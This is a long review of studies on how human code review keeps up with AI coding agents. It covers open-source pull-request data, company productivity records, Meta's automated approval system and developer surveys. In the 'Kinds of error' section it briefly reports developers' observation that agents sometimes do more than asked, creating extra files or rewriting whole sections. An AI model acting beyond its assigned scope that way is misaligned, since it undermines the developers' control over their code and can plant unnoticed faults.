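This is the best evidence that AIDev's early figures are out of date. The increase in review may not mean that the same developers became more careful, because the mix of agents and projects also changed during those months. Human reviews here also include comments from the person who ran the agent, and independent review grew much less than review overall.

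Projects seem to choose which changes to leave unreviewed. Among those that merged some PRs without review, the share of agent-written changes that went unreviewed was 25% for bug fixes, 41% for refactoring and 69% for tests. Tests do not run in the finished product, but if later runs rely on them instead of a human reviewer, a bad test can let through many bad changes.

Agent-written PRs also merged faster. In May 2025 the median time to merge was about 20 minutes for agent-written PRs and five hours for human-written ones. By early 2026 the medians were two to three hours and about eight hours. Short merge times are weak evidence of careless review, because a developer may have read the code on their own computer before opening the PR. But 50% of agent-written PRs had no review comments, compared with 38% of human-written ones, which also suggests less careful review.

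*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that, in data through June 2026, human review comments per line of code fell as the volume of code rose in leading open-source AI projects. The rate was far lower for accounts that operate fleets of agents. The rate would fall if reviewers had a fixed number of hours while agents produced more code. It would also fall if more of the code needed little comment, such as files that a program generates.

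Individual reviewers may be getting less attentive even as more PRs get a human review. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this increase with a study by Yu and colleagues, which found that reviewers approved more agent-written code and commented on less of it over time. The two findings are compatible because the first is about how many PRs get a human review and the second is about how thorough each reviewer is.

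### What reviewers discuss

When people do discuss agent-written code line by line, the conversations run slightly longer than those about human-written code. Zhong and colleagues collected 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 projects, from 2022 to November 2025. Conversations in which a person reviewed human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds of comments. Those in which a person reviewed AI-written code averaged 11.8% more, or about one extra round for every five conversations.

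In one of the longer conversations, which reached 16 turns, a reviewer asked an agent to move some of its changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, then said it had no way to create one.

Only 6,519 of the conversations involve a person reviewing agent-written code. Zhong and colleagues identified agents by the account that opened the pull request, so they counted most work from Codex and Claude Code as human. They also chose projects that relied heavily on AI reviewers, and those projects may have different habits from the rest of GitHub.

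The content of the comments differed more than their number. Questions about what the code does or why the author wrote it that way made up 31% of first comments on human-written code but 17% on agent-written code. Bare suggestions, with no question or explanation of what was wrong, made up 12% on human-written code and 33% on agent-written code. Reviewers may see little point in asking an agent for its reasons, or in teaching it something it will not remember. But such questions also help reviewers understand the code base, which was one of the main benefits of review at Microsoft and Google.

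Reviewers still supply agents with knowledge about the project. Farrag automatically searched 92,042 comments on agent-written PRs, some as recent as September 2026, for references to existing code outside the change. The search found such references in about 6.5% of the comments, probably an underestimate because it missed many. In one PR, an agent had documented a function, and the reviewer pointed out that people more often used a related one, defined in a file the agent had not touched.

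Such references were more common in larger repositories, where a contributor is less likely to know all the relevant code. Farrag tested whether this rise was steeper for agent-written PRs, since agents work only from the part of a repository they are given or find. Human-written PRs showed a similar rise, with no robust difference between the two groups. The test counts only references that name a specific piece of code, so it would miss a reviewer explaining a design without naming any.

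### Why projects turn agents' work down

Agent-written PRs are generally less likely to be merged than human-written ones. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced AIDev, found this in popular repositories. A comparison by Watanabe and colleagues, which Farrag summarizes, is more convincing because it holds the developer and the project constant. Projects merged a smaller share of the PRs that developers made with Claude Code than of those the same developers made without it.

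A lack of response from reviewers is one of the main reasons agent-written pull requests (PRs) are rejected. Farrag describes a study by Ehsani and colleagues, who read a sample of rejected agent-written PRs. In most cases, reviewers had abandoned the PR, the change duplicated other work, or its build or tests had failed. Hindi and colleagues found that most rejected PRs had no comments on specific lines. Where reviewers did comment, the most common problem was that the code didn't work properly. Watanabe and colleagues found that the stated reasons for rejecting Claude Code's work mostly concerned the project's context.

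Reviewers may abandon a PR whose code is correct, so abandonment is poor evidence about the code. The reasons for abandoning PRs are not new. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites older research on human contributions that projects declined, often because they duplicated other changes or did not fit the project's plans. Human-written PRs also stall when maintainers do not respond or contributors lose interest. A contributor can now produce a PR in minutes, but a maintainer still needs as long as before to decide whether anyone wants it.

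The same paper reports a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries about when they would review AI-written PRs. They wanted a limited change with a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. They did not reject code merely because AI wrote it. These are stated preferences, and people may behave differently when they have a long queue of PRs to review.

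Larger changes are also less likely to be merged. Destefanis and colleagues found this for every agent they studied, and Ehsani and colleagues report the same pattern overall. This fits the argument for small changes, but larger changes often attempt harder tasks, so it doesn't prove that splitting a rejected change would have gotten it merged.

Comparisons between agents are even harder to interpret, because both the work and the people submitting it differ. Bug fixes made up 40% of Copilot's PRs in the AIDev subset and 20% of Codex's, by the counts in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026). In Farrag's data, 43% of the comments on Claude Code's PRs were on PRs submitted by someone with a formal role in the project, compared with 1% for Copilot. A maintainer who submits an agent's code has usually already decided that the project wants it, so a high merge rate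 may reflect the submitter's position more than the agent's skill.

The extra work may also be making it harder for human newcomers to get their contributions merged. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an estimate by Afroz and colleagues that the merge rate for one-time contributors has fallen 18% below what it would otherwise have been. Maintainers have responded in several ways, including written rules on AI contributions.

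### Tests, corrections and later complexity

A reviewer can accept a change with less reading if it comes with good tests. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) paired 1,454 agent-written PRs with human-written ones of similar age and roughly similar size from the same repositories. Agents included test files in 32.5% of their PRs and people in 23.7%. Dautovi and Wu had expected agents to include tests less often than people.

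An existing test may already cover a change, so the researchers also applied a simple rule to PRs that altered the program's logic. A PR passed if it contained a test or if the repository already had a test file whose name suggested it covered the changed code. Of the agents' PRs, 58% passed, compared with 52% of those written by people. After the researchers adjusted for the size of the change and whether the PR linked to a reported issue, the gap shrank to three percentage points and could have been due to chance.

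Dautovi and Wu used a language model to judge broader kinds of evidence, such as whether anything showed that the change met its requirements. Agents scored 16 to 18 points higher than people. But agents linked to issues more than twice as often as people did, and the model's verdicts may partly reflect how well a PR was presented. The verdicts matched a set of human labels in only 4% to 60% of cases, depending on the question, below the 80% the researchers had required. The two people who labeled the set barely agreed with each other, so it is unclear how much of the error was the model's. The simple rule is more trustworthy, although it only establishes that a test file exists, not that the test checks the right thing.

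Later changes sometimes reveal problems that the review missed. In *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix*, Khemissi, Chouchen and colleagues (2026) looked at PRs and commits that refer back to an earlier agent-written PR. They sorted all 88 references by agents and a sample of 125 by people. Agents corrected the earlier work in 68% of their references, by fixing it, reverting it or marking it as outdated. People did so in 41% of theirs and more often built on it.

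Only 4.2% of agent-written PRs had any such reference, so these percentages are not failure rates. The data also leave out any correction that does not mention the earlier PR. Agents made most of their references within an hour of the original PR, so many of these corrections may be part of the same stretch of work rather than fixes for faults that had gone unnoticed in the product.

Measuring slower effects requires comparing whole projects over time. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) does this for projects that adopted Cursor, using difference-in-differences. This method takes the change in those projects after adoption and subtracts the change in similar projects without Cursor over the same period. The difference is the effect of Cursor if both groups would otherwise have developed alike. Adoption sped up development in the short term and made the code more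 complex in the long term.

That combination is what we would expect if Zechner's argument about accumulating errors is right, since people and agents both find complicated code harder to change. The method can mislead if projects tend to adopt Cursor as they begin a burst of work, which would have raised their speed anyway. Cursor also offers autocomplete, so the study is stronger evidence about AI tools in general than about code from unattended runs.

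## Company records: whether review keeps pace with output

Public repositories show who reviewed a change, but they contain little information about how much planned work a team finished or how many people were free to review. Companies keep better records of both. Their engineers usually track tasks in a program such as Jira, where they mark each task, called an "issue", as resolved when it is done.

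Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used such records to study whether companies that adopt coding agents finish more work. The data come from Jellyfish, whose own researchers also analyzed the length of Claude Code runs. Jellyfish combines its customers' GitHub activity with their Jira issues, work calendars, staff lists and use of AI tools. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for confidential information but not for its scientific content.

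### Hundreds of firms, before and after

Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could use difference-in-differences, as the study of Cursor in open-source projects did, to compare adopters with firms that had not yet adopted. They think the two groups would have followed similar trends without the tools, because a firm's adoption date depends largely on how long it spends on security checks, legal approval and pilots. But a firm in a hurry for results may shorten those steps and press its engineers for more output at the same time.

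Adoption here means adoption by the firm. In a related post, Chen and Stratton counted a firm as an adopter from the day it began using a business license for Copilot or Cursor, even if most of its engineers never opened the tool. The estimates therefore average over heavy users and engineers who kept working as before, and the effect on heavy users is probably larger.

The paper's first version, from January 2026, covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies and found no significant rise in features shipped, according to Jellyfish. The August version separated agents from the earlier assistants that suggest code as a person types. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the programmer Woodruff (2026) describes a November 14 revision that covers 720,542 engineers.

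| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Records end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |

The November revision changes the main result. In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out a rise in resolved issues of more than 12%, and the press reported in October that agents produced more code but no more finished work. The new estimate is above 12%, so a modest rise now looks more likely than none. Better agents or more practice in using them could explain the higher estimate, but so could the change in the set of firms.

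Finished work still grew much less than code. Dividing the increase in code by the increase in resolved issues suggests that firms now write about 27% more lines per resolved issue. Bigger issues don't appear to explain this. In August, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and they found no change in the average predicted time.

### More changes, or worse drafts?

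Part of the gap arises in review. Woodruff reports that the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose 56.1% after firms adopted agents. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer.

The simplest explanation is that reviewers have more to review. If 36% more pull requests arrive, each one waits longer unless the firm adds reviewing time. But a longer queue doesn't explain why reviewers would find more fault with each change. If anything, Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model predicts that busy reviewers will spend less time on each change.

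Reviewers found more to object to. Comments per change rose 38.6% in the November version. Requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed flat, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the August version. The flat size matters because reviewers would be expected to comment more on longer diffs. It is consistent with the other figures, since 44% more lines in 35.7% more pull requests is only about 6% more lines in each. Some of the added comments may come from AI reviewers, which 79.1% of the firms had adopted, although Woodruff says people still did most of the reviewing and commenting.

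Worse drafts therefore explain the evidence better than volume alone. Pipeline Mag goes further and warns that adding reviewers may treat the wrong cause, but more reviewers would still shorten the queue, as would better drafts, because the effects of volume and worse drafts multiply. Suppose 100 pull requests arrive and reviewers send back 20% of them once, which makes 120 readings. If 136 arrive and reviewers send back 40% of them once, they do about 190 readings, or 59% more.

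Stricter rules could produce the same pattern. Chen and Stratton also interviewed 21 people, one of whom said their company began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Under a rule like this, pull requests wait longer even if their quality hasn't changed, and senior engineers may well ask for more corrections. Another interviewee, a junior engineer, said only one senior colleague was allowed to approve changes on the project, and that colleague reviewed them about once a week.

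One account can't show how common such rules are. The rule is also only partly a rival explanation, since bad code prompted it. A better test would compare firms that changed their approval rules with firms that didn't, or check whether review slowed when the agents arrived or when the rule took effect.

Hiring would not quickly solve the problem in either case. Someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and a new employee takes time to learn the code. Firms seem to have moved existing staff from coding to review instead. By Chen and Stratton's November estimates, labor spent on coding fell 22.7% and labor spent on review rose 43.4%.

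Other company data do show larger pull requests. DX, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that their median size had grown by 64%. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from another vendor, Faros AI, for over 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but the average size grew by 154% and review time by 91%. A few enormous changes can raise an average considerably, and heavy users of AI may differ from other teams in many ways. Chen and Stratton's comparison with firms that hadn't adopted yet is more convincing, but it doesn't mean that every company's pull requests stayed small.

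### Meta's backlog and its remedy

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that monthly changes per developer at the company rose 51% in a year, and attributes more than 80% of the increase to agents. The number of lines in each change that a person merged rose 105.9%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now sends reviewers about three times as much code as a year earlier.

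Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't report by how much. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. These are trends at one company, with no comparison group, and reviewers may have slowed down for other reasons too, but the tripling of the code probably contributed.

Meta responded with RADAR, a system that approves some changes without a human reviewer. A change written by an AI agent has to pass three checks:

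1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting law and agents without a good record. Meta's refactoring agent, for example, works from standard sets of instructions, and each set needs 60 days without an incident.
2. A statistical model ranks the change by its risk of causing a production incident, a failure in the running product. Depending on its source, the change usually has to be among the safest 20% or 50%.
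3. A language model reads the code. It has to be confident, with a score of at least 8 out of 10, that every part of the change is of a safe kind, such as removing unused code or adding a test.

A change that fails any of the three checks goes to a person. The rest merge after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. Meta has already examined the rule behind purely mechanical rewrites, so they skip the last two checks. Google similarly exempts automated refactoring from its advice to keep changes small.

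For changes that engineers submit themselves, the default limit is the safest 5%. An engineer whose change passes can merge it at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. Changes that pass a stricter set of checks can skip that review too. This category probably includes some agents' work, since Adams and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may use AI for code they submit as their own.

RADAR has examined 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Compared with other changes, the ones it examined caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate, and developers undid them at a third of the rate. Experts at Meta looked at each incident and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

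These rates are weak evidence of whether RADAR reviews code as well as people do, because Meta gives it the safest changes. In a hypothetical example in the paper, the risk model flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The unflagged 90% would then cause incidents at about a fourteenth of the rate of the flagged ones. The rates would therefore differ widely even if RADAR approved everything it was given. A fair test would randomly assign changes of equal risk to RADAR or to a person.

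Meta also loosened the risk limit, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and reports that safety did not get worse. But the paper gives only one set of safety figures for the whole period, so readers can't compare the months before and after.

The time savings are probably real, though the paper misstates the main one. It says RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but no time can fall by more than 100%. DX reads the figure as 3.3 times faster, or about 70% less time. The median time changes spent waiting for review and under review fell by 35%. Part of both figures reflects the choice of changes, since simple changes would have closed sooner than others anyway.

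If RADAR handles the easy changes, reviewers have more time for the risky ones, but they also lose an easy way to learn what their colleagues are doing. Adams and colleagues think this trade-off is worthwhile for now, because the changes RADAR handles are unlike the ones people usually review, but they warn that this could change as RADAR handles more.

### A company that set out to double its output

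In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, which made it an unusually favorable place for the experiment.

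The company reached the target in the tenth month. Output hardly changed after the announcement. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. The added pull requests were larger than before and included more features and bug fixes, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting the same work into more pieces to meet the target. The gains were concentrated in newer repositories, with very little change in old ones.

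Each reviewer ended up with about twice as many pull requests. AI reviewers soon covered more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting. Chen and Stratton, by contrast, found that comments became more frequent. The target may be one reason for the difference, because it counted merged pull requests and not careful reviews. The AI reviewers may be another, because a person may have nothing to add once the author has fixed the faults an AI reviewer pointed out.

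The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, and so did the number of fixes after merging. Either the lighter review was good enough or its problems had not yet appeared by April 2026, when the records end. He and colleagues also point out that the count of merged pull requests reflected the gain in speed but not the shift of review from people to software. Evidence from open source is also mixed. Bodkin and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests were reviewed less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but they found no gap when they weighted the data by contributor.

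### From merged code to releases

A merged pull request has at least passed whatever review the company requires. In early 2026 Microsoft gave its engineers two command-line coding agents, Claude Code and its own Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) compares weeks when an engineer used one of the agents with weeks when the same engineer used neither. Engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks with Copilot CLI and 11.4% more in weeks with Claude Code.

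Comparing engineers with themselves removes the problem that keen users may be more productive people. But people open a coding tool in weeks when they have code to write and leave it closed in weeks full of meetings, so some of the increase may come from the kind of week rather than the tool. The gap between the two tools is even harder to interpret, because several engineers switched to Copilot CLI after a workshop and Microsoft has an interest in its own product doing well.

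O'Reilly cites records from CircleCI, which runs companies' automatic builds and tests, as a sign that companies are falling behind in turning merged code into usable products. Across 28 million runs, activity was very high on developers' separate branches but flat or declining on the main branch, where finished work ends up.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect of AI tools at several stages, from writing code to releasing software, and found that it shrinks in the later stages. They explain this with a weak-link model, in which each stage needs both the previous stage's output and new human effort, such as reviewing a pull request or preparing a launch. How much the extra code helps then depends on how easily it can replace that effort. They estimate this elasticity of substitution at 0.25, which is low, since zero means that one input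 can't replace the other at all.

An elasticity of 0.25 severely limits how much AI can raise output without more human effort. If AI's contribution A and human effort H count equally, output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), which equals 1 when both are 1. Doubling A while H stays at 1 raises output by 21%, and even unlimited A raises it by only 26%. Amdahl's law gives the same kind of ceiling for one person working with many agents.

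The ceiling holds only as long as the later stages need people. Eastwood writes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary for MIT Sloan, that the researchers expect AI to relieve these bottlenecks as it improves. In their November version, Chen and Stratton simulate how much this would matter. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341.4%. These projections extend a few months of data on agents over five years, so the size of the gap between them is more informative than either number.

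### Whether slower review was better review

The day before he read the November version, Woodruff wrote that most teams respond to a large increase in code by approving it without much thought. He withdrew the claim and now attributes the slowdown to reviewers "catching things and sending them back." The rise in comments and requests for changes supports this view. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly despite the additional code, which supports it more weakly.

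But the records measure how long a review lasts, and most of that time may pass while nobody is reading. If review labor rose 43.4% and pull requests rose 35.7%, and both figures apply equally to the same firms, then review labor per pull request rose only about 6%. Most of the 58.5% increase in duration would then be time spent waiting between rounds of review. Bug reports are also an imprecise check, since someone has to notice a fault and file it, and the paper has no data on outages. Woodruff adds that firms willing to pay for analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

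He also worries about what managers will do with the simulation. They could speed up review with smaller changes and better tests, or by letting one model approve another's work, and time to approval would fall either way. Distinguishing the two would require a measure of what reviewers catch, which none of these companies' records contain.

It is also hard to judge the value of finished work from company records. A resolved issue counts once whether it corrects a label or wins a customer. Jellyfish suggests that many companies use AI on old bugs and maintenance because mistakes there do little harm, which would raise the number of resolved issues more than it raises revenue. It also suggests that engineers may spend the time they save on more thorough testing, which is valuable but doesn't add to the count. Demirer and colleagues came closest to measuring value from outside company records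 by studying four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose moderately, but people did not use apps more than before.

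## Interviews and surveys: why developers keep control and what review costs them

Company records show that reviews took longer after coding agents arrived, 56% longer in Chen and Stratton's data. But researchers have to interview or survey people to learn what made the work harder for reviewers and why developers hesitate to leave agents alone. The answers also show whether other developers share Karpathy's reasons for preferring small changes.

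### How experienced developers steer agents

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers use coding agents for 45 minutes each, on tasks the developers chose, and surveyed another 99. All participants had at least three years of professional experience. The study ran from August to October 2025.

The developers kept their requests small. Huang and colleagues found that agents carried out an average of 1.8 steps per prompt for the median developer. Two developers had written plans of about 70 steps with an agent's help, but they never let it carry out more than six at a time. Another developer, who wanted his users to be able to score annotations with the number keys, described the work in three numbered steps and then asked for only the first.

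Nine of the 13 developers read every change, and all nine were working in their own field. Three others, who were doing unfamiliar work, let the agent decide how to write the code and didn't always read it. They kept track of its decisions and tried out the program, and two of them refused software packages it proposed installing. Reading less is reasonable for someone who reads such code slowly, but it means that the developers least likely to recognize a bad design also read the least code.

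The survey asked which tasks people would and wouldn't give to an agent. Huang and colleagues sorted the written answers and counted how many described agents as suitable or unsuitable for each kind of task:

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Repetitive work | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
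| Writing code that needs no checking or changes | 5 | 23 |
| Fitting into existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business rules and specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |

Respondents were also happy to give agents work they might throw away. All 12 who mentioned prototypes or small projects thought agents were suitable for such work, and one said a 2,000-line prototype could even be vibe coded. Thirty-one of the 99 respondents reported using several agents, so keeping control did not mean using only one.

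No respondent thought agents were ready to work completely on their own, even though Huang and colleagues recruited through AI-related GitHub projects, where they expected to find enthusiasts. However, the respondents answered just before agents became much more reliable at the end of 2025. Huang and colleagues expect that better tools may reduce the need to read every line, but that production software will still need human supervision.

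### What became harder for reviewers

In a larger study, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) examined the same work from the reviewer's side. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company, most of whom they chose for their heavy review load. In July and August they surveyed a random sample of developers who had recently commented on a change, and 2,590 responded. The median respondent reported reviewing for 6 to 10 hours a week.

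Respondents who had worked before AI-assisted coding also said whether each difficulty had become more common, become less common, or stayed the same.

| Difficulty | Happens at least half the time | More often than before | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
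| Poorly explained change took extra time | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| Description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Missing context in descriptions is the only difficulty here that became less common, probably because agents readily write descriptions. But authors were more often unable to explain their own changes. These answers suggest that pull requests now come with more text but that their authors understand them less. Interviewees added that the descriptions often covered what had changed but not why.

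Some interviewees blamed authors who had not read their own code. One said that when he asked an author about a choice, the author replied, "AI just did this and I left it like that." Another reviewer gave comments to an author, who passed them to the agent. The agent never got the change right, and the reviewer had spent his time doing the author's job.

Reviewers used to read less closely when a colleague had a good record, but that record is a poor guide to agent-written code the colleague may not have read. One interviewee now reviews every pull request as closely as he would an intern's.

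Interviewees described several sources of pressure to review faster. Code authors were in a hurry, and one interviewee said "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another complained that leaders think only about how quickly AI writes code and forget that someone has to review it. A third mentioned the need to merge three pull requests a week, a target that rewards authors but not reviewers.

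The survey doesn't support every complaint from the interviews. Interviewees described authors who ignored review comments and agents that repeated old mistakes, but survey respondents said both had become less common. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with heavy review loads run into these problems more often. If so, a company-wide average would not show how much of the burden falls on a few senior people.

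Only 9% of those invited gave usable answers, and developers unhappy with review may have been more likely to respond. The comparisons also rely on respondents' memories of how review used to be.

### Why AI review brought so little relief

Of the 2,590 respondents, 82% had used AI to help them review code. Most respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews (78%, against 4% who said it had made them worse) and made them faster (68%, against 11% who said slower). Yet 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier.

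Newman and colleagues compared this difficulty with four measures of how much people used AI review or saw its comments. None was associated with less trouble keeping up. People who themselves used AI for review reported slightly more trouble than those who didn't.

People may turn to AI review because they are already overwhelmed, as one interviewee did when he realized that reviews could fill eight hours a day, so this result doesn't show that AI review made things worse. He might have been even further behind without it. But the result is evidence that AI review alone doesn't solve the problem, because almost everyone at this company had access to it and most still struggled.

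Respondents had more faith in changes made before a reviewer opens the pull request. Asked to pick the two most helpful measures besides AI review tools, 27% chose having authors review their own work first, by hand or with AI, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context on what the author intended. Fewer chose writing down knowledge about the code that only team members have (19%), encouragement from management (16%), or requiring a pull request to be ready before anyone has to look at it (15%).

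The first one moves work from the reviewer to the author. It can also reduce the total work, since an author who catches a fault avoids a round of comments and corrections. But an author can meet the requirement by asking an agent to review the code, and may then understand the code no better than before.

Only 11% of respondents chose blocking pull requests above a certain size. This is weak evidence against size limits, because only 18% had used one or seen one used. Large changes were still the most common difficulty in the survey.

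These are all opinions about what helps. Newman and colleagues did not test whether any of the measures led to faster reviews or fewer faults.

### How more code could weaken review

Agarwal and colleagues tried to connect such complaints into a causal account. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads and drew a random sample of 3,100 about code review. They used language models to label the claims in the sample, then worked out by hand how the claims fit together. The resulting causal model has 26 factors and 67 links between them.

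Reviewers miss more faults mainly because agents produce more code. Each reviewer has more to read and so reads less deeply. The heavy load also tires reviewers and makes them less willing to do the job well.

Agent-written code looks polished, which can lead reviewers to relax. Often nobody can say why it is written as it is, so reviewers have to work out its purpose before they can judge it. Reviewers who distrust the code read it more closely and catch more problems, but they take longer.

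The model also includes a feedback loop in which shallow reviews lead to even shallower ones. Reviewers learn the code base and improve at reviewing by reading carefully, so shallow reviews leave them less able to judge later changes.

Agarwal and colleagues propose that reviewers who concentrate on design and intent lose some understanding of the code, even if they pay full attention. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews had moved toward such concerns. But 43% agreed and 38% disagreed that review had become less useful for understanding the code base, which is too even a split to support the claim.

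The start of the main chain has more support. Nearly half of Newman and colleagues' respondents said it had become more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted. But Chen and Stratton found that reviewers left more comments per change after firms adopted agents. Both findings can be true if the drafts got worse, because a reviewer can write more comments and still feel that the review was incomplete.

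Agarwal and colleagues present the model as a set of claims to test. The fact that many people repeat a causal explanation is poor evidence that it is true. The sources also overrepresent outspoken early adopters, some writers sell review tools, and AI may have written some of the texts.

### The reasons developers give

**Accountability.** One of Huang and colleagues' respondents reviewed everything an agent produced because "I am responsible for all code and deliverables". LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, ran a survey asking who is accountable when one agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it. Someone who starts a long unattended run could therefore be blamed for code they never saw.

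CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, which had 377 respondents in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, doesn't think accountability requires reading the code. He told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. The company instead tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose the freedom to ship unreviewed code until their record improves.

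An interviewee in Newman and colleagues' study had built his own review agent but was reluctant to let it run every day without him, because reviewing was his main way of learning what was happening in the product. A developer Huang and colleagues observed disliked agents changing things "without me actually understanding what's going on". However, one of the survey respondents never wanted to think again about the right way to do something in a particular version of a framework, since an agent could read the latest documentation.

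**Kinds of error.** Developers worry most about mistakes that look like good work. In a case from Newman and colleagues' interviews, an agent's fix solved the reported problem but caused another in the way people nearly always view their mail. The team noticed the new problem only after merging the fix. Eight of the 13 developers Huang and colleagues observed said agents might do more than they were asked, such as creating extra files or rewriting whole sections. During a long run, an agent can build on such a mistake before anyone sees it.

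This worry seems to be fading somewhat. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% of respondents reported running into AI answers that were almost right, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that the share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in April 2026. One developer whom Huang and colleagues observed said agents had helped him finish a two-week migration in three days, and he didn't think anyone had found a bug since.

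**Loss of skill.** Developers fear losing control and their sense of professional competence, according to a developer survey reported in JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Many of the writers in Agarwal and colleagues' sample argue that people who stop writing code will eventually become worse at reviewing it. Newman and colleagues found signs that learning through review is also declining. Of their respondents, 62% said their exchanges with code authors felt less like mentoring, while 19% disagreed. One interviewee felt he was now passing comments back to a model instead of teaching engineers.

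People are poor judges of whether their own skills have declined, so tests such as Shen and Tamkin's quiz are better evidence than surveys. The fear of losing skills also rests on the assumption that developers would otherwise write code by hand, but one of Huang and colleagues' respondents, who is on disability after more than 25 years in the profession, was able to program again because of agents.

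**Fatigue.** Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 56% felt more mentally drained by review than before, while 24% disagreed. Likewise, 53% had less patience and focus for it, while 19% disagreed. One writer in Agarwal and colleagues' sample found a few hours of reading AI-written code more tiring than writing code for twice as long. Willison finds supervising several agents at once exhausting, but the answers above concern review in general, so they don't show how much of the strain comes from supervising several agents.

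Developers also give up control because of fatigue. One interviewee, whom others expected to stay fully in charge of the code, described suddenly losing the patience to read it line by line. Working in small steps avoids enormous diffs but demands attention all day. A tired developer may prefer one long run, even if the result is harder to check.

**Enjoyment.** Huang and colleagues' respondents rated their enjoyment of working with agents, compared with working without them, at 5.1 out of 6, though enthusiasts were bound to give high ratings. They liked having a partner to think with, and many wanted to lead the conversation themselves. A long unattended run removes that collaboration and leaves the review. Agarwal and colleagues describe a common worry that AI is moving people from coding, which many like, to reviewing, which many don't. This shift matters less to people who care mainly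 about the finished product.

### What people say and what they do

Surveys with more varied respondents also find that developers prefer to stay in control. In Stack Overflow's April 2026 poll of 1,100 people, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making changes without approval. About 69% used a single agent.

Stack Overflow's annual survey followed in October, with 30,903 responses. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 48% trust AI when they can easily verify the output, while under 7% trust it for many tasks including important work decisions. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) lists the main uses as writing code in areas people know (67%) and finding bugs (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair systems in production. Our World in Data points out that frequent visitors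 to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey, so the respondents are not a random sample.

Stack Overflow also says that the share of respondents with some trust in AI output rose from 31% to 87% in a year. The 87% includes respondents who trust AI only when they can easily check its output. Someone who checks every answer could choose that option, so the figure is poor evidence of how many have stopped checking.

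Usage records match some of these answers. About two thirds of Codex users never had two agents running at once during one week in June 2026, which fits the 69% who said they used one. The answers about approval fit the records less well. Even before Claude Code changed its default in August, many of its users had switched off approval prompts or approved some commands in advance. But the two sources cover different people, and "autopilot" can mean skipping either the approval prompts or the review. A developer who switches off the prompts may still read the diff and feel in control.

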